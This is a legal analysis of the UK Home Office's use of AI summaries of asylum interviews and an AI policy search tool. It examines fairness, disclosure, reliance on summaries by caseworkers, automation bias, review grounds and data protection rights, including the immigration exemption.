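The March opinion concludes that claimants have a common-law right to know that the Home Office is using AI in their claims and how, and to receive the summaries. It first argues that a summary influences what the caseworker looks for in 50 pages of transcript, because it includes some facts and omits others. The Home Office can hardly dispute this in principle, since its specialists mark the summaries on whether they are useful for orientation, and a summary that didn't influence the caseworker would not be useful for that.

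An error in the summary, such as a wrong date or an omitted detention, can count against the claimant. No published case yet shows such an error leading to a refusal, so this part of the argument rests on a risk. Fairness cases often rest on risk, because the duty concerns the procedure and a claimant does not usually have to prove that the official would have decided differently. An example would still make the argument more persuasive.

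The next step in the argument is that the claimant is well placed to correct the summary. A caseworker can find any mismatch, such as a wrong month, by checking the summary against the transcript, but the claimant knows which details matter. For example, a caseworker may read past a short answer about a cousin's funeral, while the claimant knows that the police first came for him there. The claimant also has every reason to check the whole summary, which a caseworker with a target to meet does not.

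The opinion argues that these steps and the gravity of an asylum decision entitle claimants to notice of the AI summary, an explanation and a copy. It also relies on the principle of transparency. In Justice for Health (2016), the junior doctors' challenge to their new contract, the High Court said that clear notice of a policy or decision lets people make meaningful representations beforehand and challenge the result afterwards. The doctors lost, and the judgment concerned ministers' policy rather than documents on an individual's file. The opinion also cites UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which the UK adopted. Under the recommendation, people should know when an algorithm has informed a decision about them and should be able to make submissions. It is not part of domestic law, so a judge could treat it as a sign of good practice but could not enforce it.

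The opinion says the right applies "with greatest force" to the interview summary. The case for disclosing the policy search tool's answers is weaker, because the Home Office publishes the underlying country policy notes and a claimant's lawyer can quote the relevant passage to the caseworker without seeing the tool's answer.

Allen, Masters and Jackson qualify their conclusion, writing that the failure to inform claimants is "likely to be unlawful". Earlier in their opinion, they say they expect judicial reviews to raise the general question of whether people have a right to know about AI in decisions that affect them. The opinion is advice to a campaigning client, and the courts have not ruled on the point.

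### The reply that the summary is a working note

The Home Office has not set out a full legal defence, but its stated reason for not telling claimants suggests the best one. Norris described the summary tool to Parliament as "an aid to case working". On that view, the summary is like a caseworker's notes or a colleague's briefing, which officials do not send out for comment. Claimants have the evidence, which is the interview record, and receive the case against them in the refusal letter.

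This reply is stronger than critics tend to acknowledge. Suppose the summary wrongly records that a claimant dated her arrest to March, and the caseworker refuses the claim because her written statement gives the date as April. The contradiction will appear in the refusal letter as a reason. She can then find the page of the record where she said April and show that the reason is false, without having seen the summary. She may also notice omissions this way, for example if the letter does not mention a detention that she described at length.

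Home Office guidance tells caseworkers to give claimants a chance to explain inconsistencies, and the interview is the place to do that. The AI summary is produced after the interview, so a claimant may first learn of a contradiction it creates from the refusal letter. Doody allows for a response after the decision in some contexts, and the Home Office would say that the appeal provides it. But an appeal may not undo the damage, since it can mean many more months of waiting over a mistake that the claimant could have corrected by email.

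The refusal letter also gives only the reasons the caseworker wrote down. A summary that changed "I think it was March" to "it was March" may make the claimant sound too sure of herself, and therefore rehearsed. The caseworker might then write that her account lacked credibility overall, without citing anything she could trace to the summary. Errors like this are claimants' best reason for wanting to see the summary itself, but they are also the hardest to prove.

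### When courts have ordered disclosure of internal material

The law on internal documents generally favours the Home Office. In the House of Lords case *R (on the application of Edwards and another (Appellant)) v Environment Agency* (2008), local residents challenged the permit for a cement works in Rugby. The Environment Agency had consulted the public but had not disclosed internal reports on the plant's dust. The Court of Appeal held that fairness would not generally require a public body to disclose its internal workings as part of a consultation, according to the environmental news site edie. But the court said that if officials come across internal material that could be significant to the decision, fairness may require them to let people respond to it.

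The Lords were even more doubtful, and according to the summary in Estates Gazette, they questioned whether the agency had to disclose internal decision-making documents prepared after a long consultation. They did not have to settle this, because nobody challenged the lower courts' finding of an irregularity. The people in Rugby were also not answering a case against them personally, and a judge could fairly expect more openness towards one person who fears torture than towards the public at large.

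The closest authority comes from immigration appeals over alleged marriages of convenience. Home Office interviewers question the couple and then record their own comments on a form. In *Miah* (2014), the Upper Tribunal held that the Home Office must disclose that form "as a matter of course" because a fair hearing required it. In *Nimo* (2020), the Upper Tribunal ruled that this was wrong. It held that the Home Office's duty of disclosure in an immigration appeal is a duty not to knowingly mislead, and that neither this duty nor tribunal rules require it to produce the interviewer's comments in every case.

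Nimo is awkward for claimants because its facts are so similar to theirs. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *How can the Home Office be prevented from withholding important information*, the refusal rested largely on discrepancies between the spouses' interview answers. An official had interpreted those answers in a document the couple had not seen, and the tribunal still declined to make disclosure automatic. A duty not to knowingly mislead would also do little about AI errors, since a caseworker who has not noticed an error in a summary would not be knowingly misleading anyone.

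Even so, Nimo does not settle the matter. It concerned disclosure during an appeal, when a judge was about to hear the evidence afresh, whereas the March opinion mostly concerns what claimants should have before the first decision. Nimo rejected a rule requiring disclosure in every case, so disclosure could still be required where a particular document matters. It also left in place the wider principle in Miah, restated in a later appeal, the Upper Tribunal's *IA/45919/2014 & IA/45928/2014*, that fairness requires the Home Office to alert people to the essential elements of the case against them. The Court of Appeal, which hears appeals from the Upper Tribunal, could also take a different view.

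On the other side, the March opinion compares the summaries with failures of disclosure in four judgments. The most useful is Eisai (2008). NICE, the body that advises the health service on which medicines to fund, had used a computer model to assess an Alzheimer's drug and given the manufacturer a read-only copy. The Court of Appeal held that fairness required NICE to provide a version the company could run, because the company could not otherwise test whether the model was reliable. Ames (2018) concerned a calculator that the Legal Aid Agency used in setting barristers' fees. In Roberts (2025), the High Court found it unfair to divert a tenant's benefit payments to his landlord without hearing from him first.

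In Eisai and Ames, the undisclosed tool added something new to the decision: an estimate of a drug's value in Eisai and a fee in Ames. The Home Office can argue that a summary adds nothing, because everything in it comes from a record the claimant already has. That is true if the summary is accurate. But if it invents a party membership or changes a date, it gives the caseworker new information that the claimant has had no chance to answer. Under the Court of Appeal's approach in Edwards, that looks like internal material of potential significance. Neither the claimant nor a court can tell whether the summary is accurate without seeing it.

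### What would strengthen each side

The Home Office's position depends heavily on caseworkers reading the full record. The March opinion concedes that "no issue would arise" if they do so properly, but this concerns whether the caseworker took the evidence into account, not fairness. Logs showing that caseworkers opened the transcript, and for how long, would greatly help the department. Page references to the record for each statement in the summary would also help a great deal, because a caseworker could check a doubtful date before relying on it. Proof that caseworkers skip the record would badly damage the defence that the summary is a working note, because they would then be using it as the evidence.

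The most useful evidence for a claimant would be a refusal letter that repeats an error found in the AI summary but nowhere in the record. It would show that the summary had influenced the reasoning and that the claimant had no chance to respond to it. A lawyer would need the summary to identify such an error. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes the Open Rights Group as saying that the opinion could allow challenges by claimants who believe AI played a part in their assessments. Few claimants will have reason to believe this if nobody tells them that AI was used. They may be able to get a copy of the summary under data protection law, if they know to ask for it.

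A court could accept only part of the opinion's conclusion. The argument for telling claimants about the summary is the strongest, because this would put almost no burden on the Home Office and claimants can hardly use their other rights without it. A right to comment on every summary before the decision is harder to derive from the case law. It would also be difficult in practice, because many claimants would need an interpreter or a lawyer to check a summary written in English, and a round of comments would add time to a system with tens of thousands of people waiting.

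The Home Office could avoid most of that cost by enclosing the summary with each refusal letter. Claimants who won would not need it, nobody would wait longer for a decision, and refused claimants could compare the summary with the record before deciding whether to appeal. This would not prevent wrong refusals, so it falls short of the demands in the March opinion. The department would struggle to object on grounds of expense, since the summary already exists and is short by design.

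## Whether a caseworker who relies on a summary decides lawfully

The Home Office's main defence is that a caseworker reads all the evidence before deciding each claim. In a written answer on 28 April 2026, the day after the summary tool went live, Norris told Parliament that the department had designed it around the "human in the loop" principle, under which software may help but a person makes the decision. Caseworkers could not use the tool to decide a claim and had to "read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant". In October, according to Bot Mutiny, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and "cannot be used in isolation".

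The lawyers who criticise the tools largely accept that caseworkers still make the decisions. In the March opinion, Allen, Masters and Jackson write that caseworkers do not appear to be handing their judgement over to software, so the three lawyers do not rely on the rule against unlawful delegation. They are concerned that a caseworker may decide from the summary instead of the evidence. Martha Dark, the founder of Foxglove, similarly warned in The Star's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* (2025) that a human in the loop may still decide based on inaccurate information.

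The defence therefore depends on whether caseworkers read the full record. When Allen, Masters and Jackson signed their opinion in February 2026, they could find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to do so. Norris's answer partly fills that gap by describing such an instruction, but the Home Office has published no evidence that caseworkers follow it. It has also refused to give the Open Rights Group information about how it trains caseworkers.

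### Whether caseworkers read the full record

A month before the rollout, Norris told Parliament that pilot users had reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than their colleagues. Allen, Masters and Jackson argue that a caseworker who reads the entire record to check the summary should save little or no time, so they suspect that caseworkers rely on the summaries to a material extent.

The pilot figures do not prove that caseworkers who used the tool skipped parts of the transcript. A two-hour interview through an interpreter produces roughly 9,000 words of English, assuming that people speak at 150 words a minute and that half the time goes on the other language. Reading that at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute takes about 38 minutes. Caseworkers with the tool spent an average of about 49 minutes on each transcript, which is enough for one complete reading and a few notes. Those without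 it spent about 72 minutes, so the saving could have come from less rereading and note-taking. But a 50-page transcript of 15,000 words would take over an hour to read, and the average could include some caseworkers who read everything and others who skipped most of it.

Some users described the summary as a refresher, which would be fairly harmless for a caseworker who had conducted the interview. It may be common for the same caseworker to interview and decide. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports a survey for the borders inspector in which 73% of caseworkers said that they always or often used this "interview-decide" model. For a caseworker who takes over a claim, the summary may be the first account of the interview they see. Staff turnover makes this more likely. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after about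 11 months in the job.

The spokesperson described the tools as help with "navigating" interview records, but the pilot's summaries had no page references to navigate by.

Tuckett's inspectors worked between June and December 2025, before the full rollout of the summary tool, and only six of the 252 caseworkers who answered the survey question about AI had used it, so their findings describe the conditions into which the Home Office introduced the tool rather than its effects. In July 2025 the department raised productivity targets, although none of its core asylum units was meeting the quality target. In the survey, 84% of caseworkers said senior managers prioritised quantity, and 2% said quality. Most (86%) disagreed that targets were at the right level, and half said they did not regularly meet them. Inspectors examined 102 case files and found caseworkers failing to explore material facts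 and recording and assessing relevant facts poorly. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, Tuckett said the standard of decisions was at an "unacceptable level".

Unhappy staff may have been more likely to answer the survey, and the Home Office pointed out that staff turnover was lower than in 2021. But a caseworker who is behind on a target has an obvious reason to read only the summary. The inspectors also found more direct evidence that caseworkers do not always follow instructions about AI. Some had used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the department does not permit Copilot for either purpose. Managers said they had dealt with these cases.

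### How people use machine summaries

After the second round of the pilot, the Home Office interviewed 11 users of the summary tool about over-reliance. None thought the summary had influenced their decisions or could do so. Their answers are weak evidence that it didn't, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them. The answers are also hard to reconcile with Norris's statement in June 2026 that AI gives caseworkers information that can "further inform choices".

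Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. Allen, Masters and Jackson cite a 2025 review of it by Romeo and Conti. In an earlier review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Much of that research concerned cockpits and control rooms. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in office work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about its output, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported thinking more critically.

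If asylum caseworkers behave similarly, the newest are the most likely to rely on a summary. In Tuckett's survey, 43% were dissatisfied with their training and 44% had received no mentoring. But Lee and colleagues relied on self-reports, and none of this research tested asylum caseworkers. They may be more careful because they know a mistake could lead to someone's death.

The Open Rights Group adds that writing a summary helps officials to order their thoughts. This is plausible, since anyone who condenses an interview has to decide what matters in it, whereas a caseworker with the tool starts from a selection the software has made. The Home Office could measure the effect by removing one important fact from each of a set of test summaries and counting how many caseworkers notice, but it has published no such test.

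### What the quality checks can show

As part of its regular quality checks, the Home Office assesses whether the caseworker considered all the documents in a claim. According to Tuckett, the routine sample covers 2% of decisions, after the department lowered an earlier target of 3.5%. Inspectors calculated that 54% of the decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory. The Home Office's figure was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two.

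A reviewer can see that a refusal letter omits a detention described on page 31 of the record, but not whether the caseworker read that page. A caseworker who used only an accurate summary could write a letter that passes review, and one who read every page could still fail by forgetting to mention the detention.

The small sample is another limitation. A caseworker who decides 100 claims a year would have about two of them checked. If the caseworker skipped the record in ten of the 100, the sample would have only a 19% chance of including any of those ten, and the reviewer might still notice nothing wrong. Senior staff are also supposed to check the reviewers' work, but in some units they were not doing so. Where they did, they found only 38% of the reviews of decisions satisfactory.

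These checks may become less informative. In December 2025, Norris told Parliament that the Home Office was working on an AI assistant for writing asylum letters. A detailed refusal letter is now some evidence that a caseworker thought about the details, but it will be weaker evidence if software drafts the letter as well as the summary. Even logs of when caseworkers opened the transcript could not show how carefully they read it.

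### Ignoring relevant evidence

An official acts unlawfully by ignoring something that the law requires them to consider, or something so obviously important that no reasonable official would ignore it. The Immigration Rules require asylum caseworkers to consider the claimant's relevant statements and documents, and relevant facts about the claimant's country of origin. Allen, Masters and Jackson argue that the caseworker must do this personally, so it is not enough for the model to have processed the whole transcript.

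A claimant would need to show that the caseworker did not take into account something important in the record. The refusal letter is the obvious place to look, because courts expect its reasoning to show that the caseworker considered every factor that might help the claimant. If the letter rejects a woman's account of her political activity without mentioning her detention, she can challenge the decision without seeing the AI summary or proving that it caused the omission.

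The Home Office's usual answer is that a letter need not discuss every piece of evidence. The caseworker may have read about the detention and given it little weight, which is normally for the caseworker to decide. This is convincing for a minor detail, such as the name of a street, but much less so for a detention that could decide the claim. Other facts fall in between because their importance depends on the rest of the account, and for those, knowing whether the caseworker opened the transcript would help a great deal.

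### When a briefing is enough

Ministers regularly make decisions from officials' summaries, and the courts allow it. In National Association of Health Stores (2005), the claimants challenged a ban on kava-kava, a herbal product, complaining that officials had left an expert's views out of the minister's briefing. The Court of Appeal rejected the government's argument that a minister is legally presumed to know everything the department's officials know. A minister who takes a decision personally has to know whatever the law requires them to consider, but officials may leave out other material. The challenge failed because the law did not require the minister to know the expert's views.

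The court drew on an Australian case, Peko-Wallsend (1986), in which a minister had to decide whether to recommend granting land to Aboriginal owners. A mining company had told the government that much of a valuable uranium deposit lay on that land, and officials left this out of their summary. The High Court of Australia held that the minister had to take this information into account. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that ministers may rely on summaries, and that omitting something insignificant does no harm. But a minister who relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact has failed to consider that fact.

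By that reasoning, a caseworker could work from a summary containing everything material, but not from one that left out a detention, even if a transcript on the same computer recorded it. In the Australian case, the mining company had supplied its information late and the officials' summary omitted it. A claimant who corrects the interview record after the tool has summarised it would be in a similar position.

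The analogy is weak in other respects too. A minister choosing a national policy may face thousands of pages and has to delegate the reading, whereas a caseworker's job is to assess one person's account, and 50 pages is manageable. The official who writes a ministerial briefing knows the issue, can answer the minister's questions and is accountable for what the briefing leaves out. A language model is not accountable for its omissions, and it may leave out a passage that nobody has judged unimportant.

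Another difference is that the minister in the kava-kava case needed the substance of the expert's views, while an asylum caseworker may need a claimant's exact words, including any hesitation over a date, to judge credibility. Even a good summary will often leave out the wording that this judgement depends on.

The Home Office's own instructions are another obstacle to relying on a summary. In Mandalia (2015), a student visa case, the Supreme Court confirmed that the department must follow its policies unless it has a good reason not to. If its guidance contains the requirement Norris described, a caseworker who reads only the summary breaches that guidance, however accurate the summary is. The claimant could still struggle to show that the breach made any difference.

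### Mistakes of fact

A court can also set aside a decision because the official got a fact wrong. In E (2004), an asylum case, the Court of Appeal set four conditions. The official must have made a mistake about an existing fact, which can include whether certain evidence was available. The true position must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable. The claimant and their advisers must not have caused the mistake. Finally, the mistake must have played a material part in the reasoning, though not necessarily a decisive one.

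Errors in AI summaries can meet the first two conditions unusually well if the claimant describes the mistake carefully. The parties may dispute whether the police detained her in April, but the interview record shows whether she said they did.

This ground is less useful for omissions. A letter that omits a detention makes no factual mistake about it unless it states that she never reported one. An interpreter's mistake over a date would appear in the transcript too, so she would need the audio recording to prove it. Refusal letters also tend to give several reasons, so the Home Office can argue that the wrong date played no material part.

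Allen, Masters and Jackson rely on the pilot's 9% error rate to argue that there is a significant risk of decisions based on mistakes. The error rate makes it likely that some decisions were, but a claimant has to identify a mistake in the decision in their own case. The Open Rights Group states in a social media post that AI "hallucinated a document that led to an asylum application being denied". If so, the case could meet all four conditions, but one sentence in a post is too little to show what happened. The post does not identify the tool, and the error may instead have come from the improper use of ChatGPT that the inspectors found.

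### Whether the Home Office made reasonable enquiries

The duty of enquiry comes from Tameside (1976), where Lord Diplock said the court must decide whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. For the AI tools, the duty applies mainly to the Home Office's decision to introduce them and keep using them, so the relevant evidence is the department's testing and planning rather than one claimant's file.

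Allen, Masters and Jackson argue that the duty is heightened because the stakes for claimants are high. In their view, the Home Office needed to measure how often each tool was inaccurate, find out whether the tools affected the quality of decisions, assess the risk of bias and consider alternatives. It then had to keep monitoring all of this after the rollout. They suggest, as one alternative, a tool that indexes the transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which the claimant describes torture. This would reduce the time spent searching and direct the caseworker to the claimant's own words.

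Claimants face a difficulty because courts largely let the official decide how far to enquire, and intervene only if no reasonable official could have thought the information sufficient. The Home Office ran pilots with comparison groups, had specialists check every pilot summary, and sampled 203 more summaries after the rollout. A judge could find this testing inadequate in places but still reasonable overall.

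The Home Office is more open to legal challenge over the policy search tool, for which it has published no error rate, and over what it has done since the live sample. Its own specialists failed more than a fifth of the summaries at first review, so the obvious next step was to check whether caseworkers notice the errors. If the Home Office has not tried to find out, its position is weaker than it was in April, because it now knows about the problem.

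### Flawed reasoning

A decision can be unlawful because of how the official reached it, even if another official could reasonably have reached the same result. In Law Society (2018), the High Court considered a cut to criminal defence solicitors' fees for cases with large amounts of prosecution evidence. The court said a decision can be irrational if, for example, an important step in the reasoning has no evidence behind it or there is a serious error of logic or method. The government lost, partly because it had relied on a faulty statistical analysis.

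In an individual claimant's case, this ground overlaps with mistake of fact. If a refusal letter calls her inconsistent for giving two dates but the record contains only one, no evidence supports that finding. The ground can also apply if the summary omits her doubt about a date and the caseworker finds her dishonest because she seemed certain.

Claimants could also use this ground to challenge the rollout. The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions in a pilot where specialists had already removed the faulty summaries. If officials relied on this finding to justify giving caseworkers unchecked summaries, they came close to the kind of methodological error the court criticised in 2018. The Home Office could reply that it relied mainly on caseworkers reading the full record, with the pilot as supporting evidence. The papers in which officials recommended the rollout would help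 to show how much they relied on the pilot, but the Home Office has not published them.

### What Article 3 requires

Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment without exception, and prevents the UK from removing someone to a country where they face a real risk of either. The European Court of Human Rights has derived from this a duty to examine the risk independently and rigorously before removal. Allen, Masters and Jackson argue that leaving asylum decisions to AI would breach this duty, but that using AI with proper safeguards and human review would not necessarily do so. They think a practice that lets caseworkers overlook material facts, without adequate safeguards, is unlikely to be rigorous enough.

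To succeed, a claimant would have to show more than a poor first decision. The safeguards the opinion refers to include "a robust appeals process", and a judge who hears the claimant and examines the evidence afresh before removal may supply the rigour that the caseworker did not. The argument is therefore strongest where there is no such hearing. For example, the Home Office can certify some claims as clearly unfounded, which removes the right of appeal. If a caseworker certified a claim after reading only a summary that omitted an account of torture, it would be hard to describe the examination as rigorous.

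### One bad decision or a bad system

A claimant who challenges a single refusal can use the record, the letter and the ordinary rules about evidence and reasoning. How well the tool works for other people hardly matters. An organisation that wants a court to stop the Home Office using the tool has a harder task, because the official policy that caseworkers read everything is lawful.

In A (2021), a case about police disclosure of information on sex offenders, the Supreme Court held that a policy is unlawful if it authorises or encourages officials to break the law, but not merely because some officials might misapply it. The court took the same approach on the same day in BF (Eritrea), which concerned guidance on assessing the age of young asylum seekers. This approach is a problem for the March opinion, which repeatedly refers to a "significant risk" that caseworkers will overlook evidence.

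A challenger could address this problem in two ways. The first is to argue that the Home Office failed to make reasonable enquiries or reasoned badly when it introduced the tool. Those grounds concern the department's own decision, so they do not depend on proving that caseworkers disobey instructions. The second is to show that the system makes the instructions impossible to follow. In Detention Action (2015), the Court of Appeal struck down the rules for fast-track asylum appeals because their timetable was too tight to be fair. If caseworkers' targets left too little time per claim to read a typical transcript, the written instruction to read it would be a poor defence.

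The existing evidence falls short of that. The caseworkers in Tuckett's survey thought their targets were too high, but most were not using the summary tool, and the pilot's 49 minutes per transcript was enough to read an average one. The scale of the problem also depends on how often caseworkers skip the record, which nobody has measured. If 22% of summaries were faulty and caseworkers skipped the record in 10% of claims, whatever the quality of the summary, about 220 of every 10,000 claims would have both a faulty summary and an unread record. If they skipped it in half of all claims, the figure would be 1,100. Some of those faults would not affect the outcome.

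## What data protection law gives a claimant

A claimant can ask the Home Office for the AI summary without showing that it contains an error or that the caseworker relied on it. This right comes from the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the version of EU data protection law that the UK kept after Brexit, and the Data Protection Act 2018, which supplements it. These laws also require the department to keep the summary accurate and to tell claimants how it uses their information, even if every caseworker reads the full interview record.

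### Why the summary is personal data

Personal data is information that relates to an identifiable person, so a summary of someone's asylum interview consists almost entirely of it. As Allen, Masters and Jackson point out, much of it probably also belongs to the "special categories" that Article 9 of the UK GDPR protects most strongly. These include information that reveals a person's ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, or that concerns their health, sex life or sexual orientation. These categories overlap heavily with the Refugee Convention's grounds for protection, so a summary that left out such information would be of little use to a caseworker. The Home Office acknowledges in its privacy notice that it processes such information when it considers asylum claims.

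Article 9 prohibits this processing unless an exception applies, and the Home Office relies on the one for substantial public interest. Under Schedule 1 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a government department can use that exception if the processing is necessary both for one of its functions and for reasons of substantial public interest. Deciding asylum claims clearly qualifies. A claimant could argue that using a language model to process the interview is not necessary, since caseworkers managed without one for decades. But courts usually ask whether a less intrusive method would achieve the aim reasonably well, not whether the processing is indispensable. An index of the transcript, which the three lawyers suggest instead, would involve the same sensitive information. The claimant's argument would be stronger if the summaries turned out to save no time.

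The Home Office could also try to treat the summary as internal analysis. In YS (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked for the memos in which officials had assessed their cases. The EU's Court of Justice, whose rulings then bound British courts, held that the facts about each applicant were personal data but the legal analysis was not. This ruling helps claimants seeking an AI summary, because the summary consists of facts about them, but it would help them less with a caseworker's note on whether those facts meet the refugee test.

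### What the Home Office has to tell claimants

Article 5 of the UK GDPR requires the Home Office to process personal data transparently. Article 13 lists what it has to tell people when it collects personal data from them, including what the data will be used for and who will receive it. Allen, Masters and Jackson say the department breaches these duties if it does not tell claimants that it will use the summary tool.

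Article 13 may not require the Home Office to tell claimants that it uses ChatGPT models. The article requires the department to state why it uses personal information, and its privacy notice says that it does so to decide asylum claims. An official who types up an interview does not have to tell the claimant which word processor they use. However, few claimants would expect software to rewrite their account of torture, so the general duty of transparency in Article 5 gives them a better argument.

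The department also gives little detail about who receives the data. The recipients include Microsoft, whose platform runs the summary tool, and Amazon, whose cloud stores the data, according to the Open Rights Group's January paper. The UK GDPR counts contractors as recipients even though the Home Office remains responsible for what they do with data on its behalf. The October 2023 text of the privacy notice gives examples of contractors, including firms that take visa payments and escort people, but no cloud or AI companies. The department only has to give categories of recipient, so it could fix this by adding one more example.

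Claimants also have a right to object to the Home Office's processing of their data, because the department relies on carrying out a public task as its legal basis for most of that processing. It must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the claimant's interests. A claimant could ask the caseworker to work from the interview record alone, and the department would lose only the time that the tool saves. Few claimants will do this while the Home Office does not tell them that the tool exists.

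### Whether an omission makes a summary inaccurate

Personal data must also be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The Home Office must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what it uses the data for. The Data Protection Act defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact".

The relevant fact for an interview summary is what the claimant said, so a summary that gives the month as March when the transcript gives April is incorrect. The word "misleading" extends the definition to many omissions, though not normally to minor ones. Suppose a summary records that a woman organised for a banned party and left the country in May, but omits her detention in April. Both statements are true, but a caseworker could reasonably conclude that nothing happened to her in between.

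The Home Office would reply that every summary leaves things out and that accuracy depends on purpose. It could cite Nowak (2017), a case about an exam script, in which the EU's Court of Justice said that the accuracy and completeness of data should be judged by the purpose for which it was collected. A gap is less likely to mislead if the summary only introduces the case to someone about to read the whole transcript. But the relevance score that Illingworth found on the department's marking form suggests that the department expects a good summary to contain the most important facts.

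Claimants can have an omission fixed without winning this argument. Article 16 gives them a right to have inaccurate data corrected and a separate right to have incomplete data completed, for example by adding their own statement.

Allen, Masters and Jackson write that the Home Office will be in breach if the tool produces inaccurate summaries. The emphasis on reasonable steps arguably allows for more mistakes than they suggest, especially mistakes that the Home Office finds and corrects. But the Home Office knows from the live sample that faulty summaries are common, so it needs to explain what it does about those that nobody checks. Its best answer is that caseworkers read the full record. This may protect the decision, but it leaves the inaccurate summary on the claimant's file, where another official could rely on it later. The 2023 privacy notice gave a typical retention period of 15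 years after the last action in a case, although the Home Office revised that part of the notice in January 2026.

### The data protection impact assessments

Article 35 requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The article lists large-scale processing of special category data as an example, so the summary tool almost certainly needed a DPIA. The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the organisation has to consult the Information Commission before processing begins.

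Norris told Parliament on 13 April 2026 that the Home Office had completed DPIAs for both tools before the pilots. That meets the basic requirement, but Article 35 also requires a review when the risk changes. The national rollout ended the pilot's specialist check of every summary. A week later, another Home Office minister, Mike Tapp, said the department was updating the tools' equality assessments after the pilots, but did not say it was updating the DPIAs.

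The law does not require the Home Office to publish these assessments. In July 2025 it refused a freedom of information request for them because the tools were at an early stage. A week before the summary tool went live, Tapp told Parliament that the department had not confirmed whether it would publish them. Alsherif and Deen reported in June that it had published neither. According to the October report, it had by then released them only in redacted form.

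The ICO had supported a similar refusal in December 2025, when it allowed the Home Office to withhold all the DPIAs for its Strategic Facial Matching project on the ground that they related to the formulation of government policy. That reasoning is harder to apply to a tool that every caseworker already has. The value of the redacted copies depends on which passages the department removed. The most useful passages would be those that estimate how often the summaries would be wrong or show whether the department was relying mainly on caseworkers to catch the errors.

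### Whether the tools make automated decisions

The UK GDPR has extra rules for important decisions that software makes without human involvement. Article 22 used to prohibit these decisions, with narrow exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retrospectively, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The new articles therefore cover the whole period since the summary tool's rollout, but not the pilots or the policy search tool's first months in general use.

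Organisations can now make most automated decisions if they tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and give them access to a human who can intervene. The regulator, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, described this as a change from a prohibition to "a right of challenge with safeguards". The law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making* notes that strict limits remain for special category data. A fully automated asylum decision would nearly always use such data, so it would usually need the claimant's explicit consent or specific authority in law.

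These rules cover a decision only if it has a legal or similarly significant effect and is made with "no meaningful human involvement". Refusing asylum has such an effect. The Home Office makes its usual argument that the rules don't apply because a caseworker decides every claim. The 2023 text of the privacy notice's section on automation described the old Article 22, and the Home Office's change log records no revision of that section since.

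The regulator's warning to employers about AI in recruitment gives some idea of what counts as meaningful human involvement. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a person must be actively and genuinely involved before the decision takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. A caseworker who reads the transcript, weighs the evidence and writes reasons easily meets this standard. Even one who reads only the summary probably does, because the tool recommends no outcome and the caseworker still has to assess credibility and conditions in the claimant's country. That caseworker may well be acting unlawfully by ignoring relevant evidence, but it would be hard to call the decision automated.

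A claimant's best argument relies on SCHUFA (2023), a German case about credit scores. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. The British regulator also proposes a wide meaning for "decision" in its draft guidance. A claimant could argue that the software decides which parts of the interview matter, and that the caseworker then relies heavily on its selection. However, British courts do not have to follow EU rulings made after Brexit, and a summary does not rate a claimant's chances the way a credit score rates a borrower's. The comparison would be stronger if the Home Office's planned letter-writing assistant also drafted the reasons for refusal.

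Claimants can already rely on the new articles, but the ICO's guidance on them is still in draft. The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026, and its consultation closed on 29 May. In *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, it says it will withdraw its previous guidance, written for the old law, once the new version is final. It also plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations are inconsistent about meaningful human involvement, so clearer guidance would help.

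None of this affects the rights to transparency, accuracy, access and correction, which apply however much a human is involved.

### The immigration exemption

Schedule 2 of the Data Protection Act lets the Home Office restrict some data rights where honouring them would be likely to prejudice immigration control. The ICO's guide *Immigration exemption* lists these as the rights to be informed, to obtain access, to have data erased, to restrict its use and to object. The exemption does not cover the right to have data corrected, but people can hardly correct a document they have not seen. Lawyers often call access the "gateway" right for this reason, as the Court of Appeal noted in *The3Million v SSHD* (2023).

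The Open Rights Group and the3million, which campaigns for EU citizens in the UK, defeated two earlier versions of the exemption in court. Under Article 23 of the UK GDPR, the government can restrict these rights only through legislation that contains specific provisions on matters such as safeguards against abuse and the risks to individuals. The original exemption had none, so the Court of Appeal ruled it unlawful in May 2021 and gave the government until 31 January 2022 to amend it.

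The second version relied on a policy document for much of what was missing. Mondaq's *High Court Highlights Important Distinction Between Policy And Legislation* (2023) explains that the High Court held in March 2023 that a policy document could not replace legislation. The Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal that December.

The Home Office had used the exemption widely. The Open Rights Group's *Immigration Exemption judged unlawful, excessive, wrong by Court of Appeal* put its use at up to 72% of access requests in 2021. In January 2024, the two groups gave a figure of 66% in a fundraising appeal, *Help us to defend migrants' data rights in the Court of Appeal*. Both figures come from the winning side in the litigation and predate the current rules. They do not show whether the department withheld a whole file or a single line.

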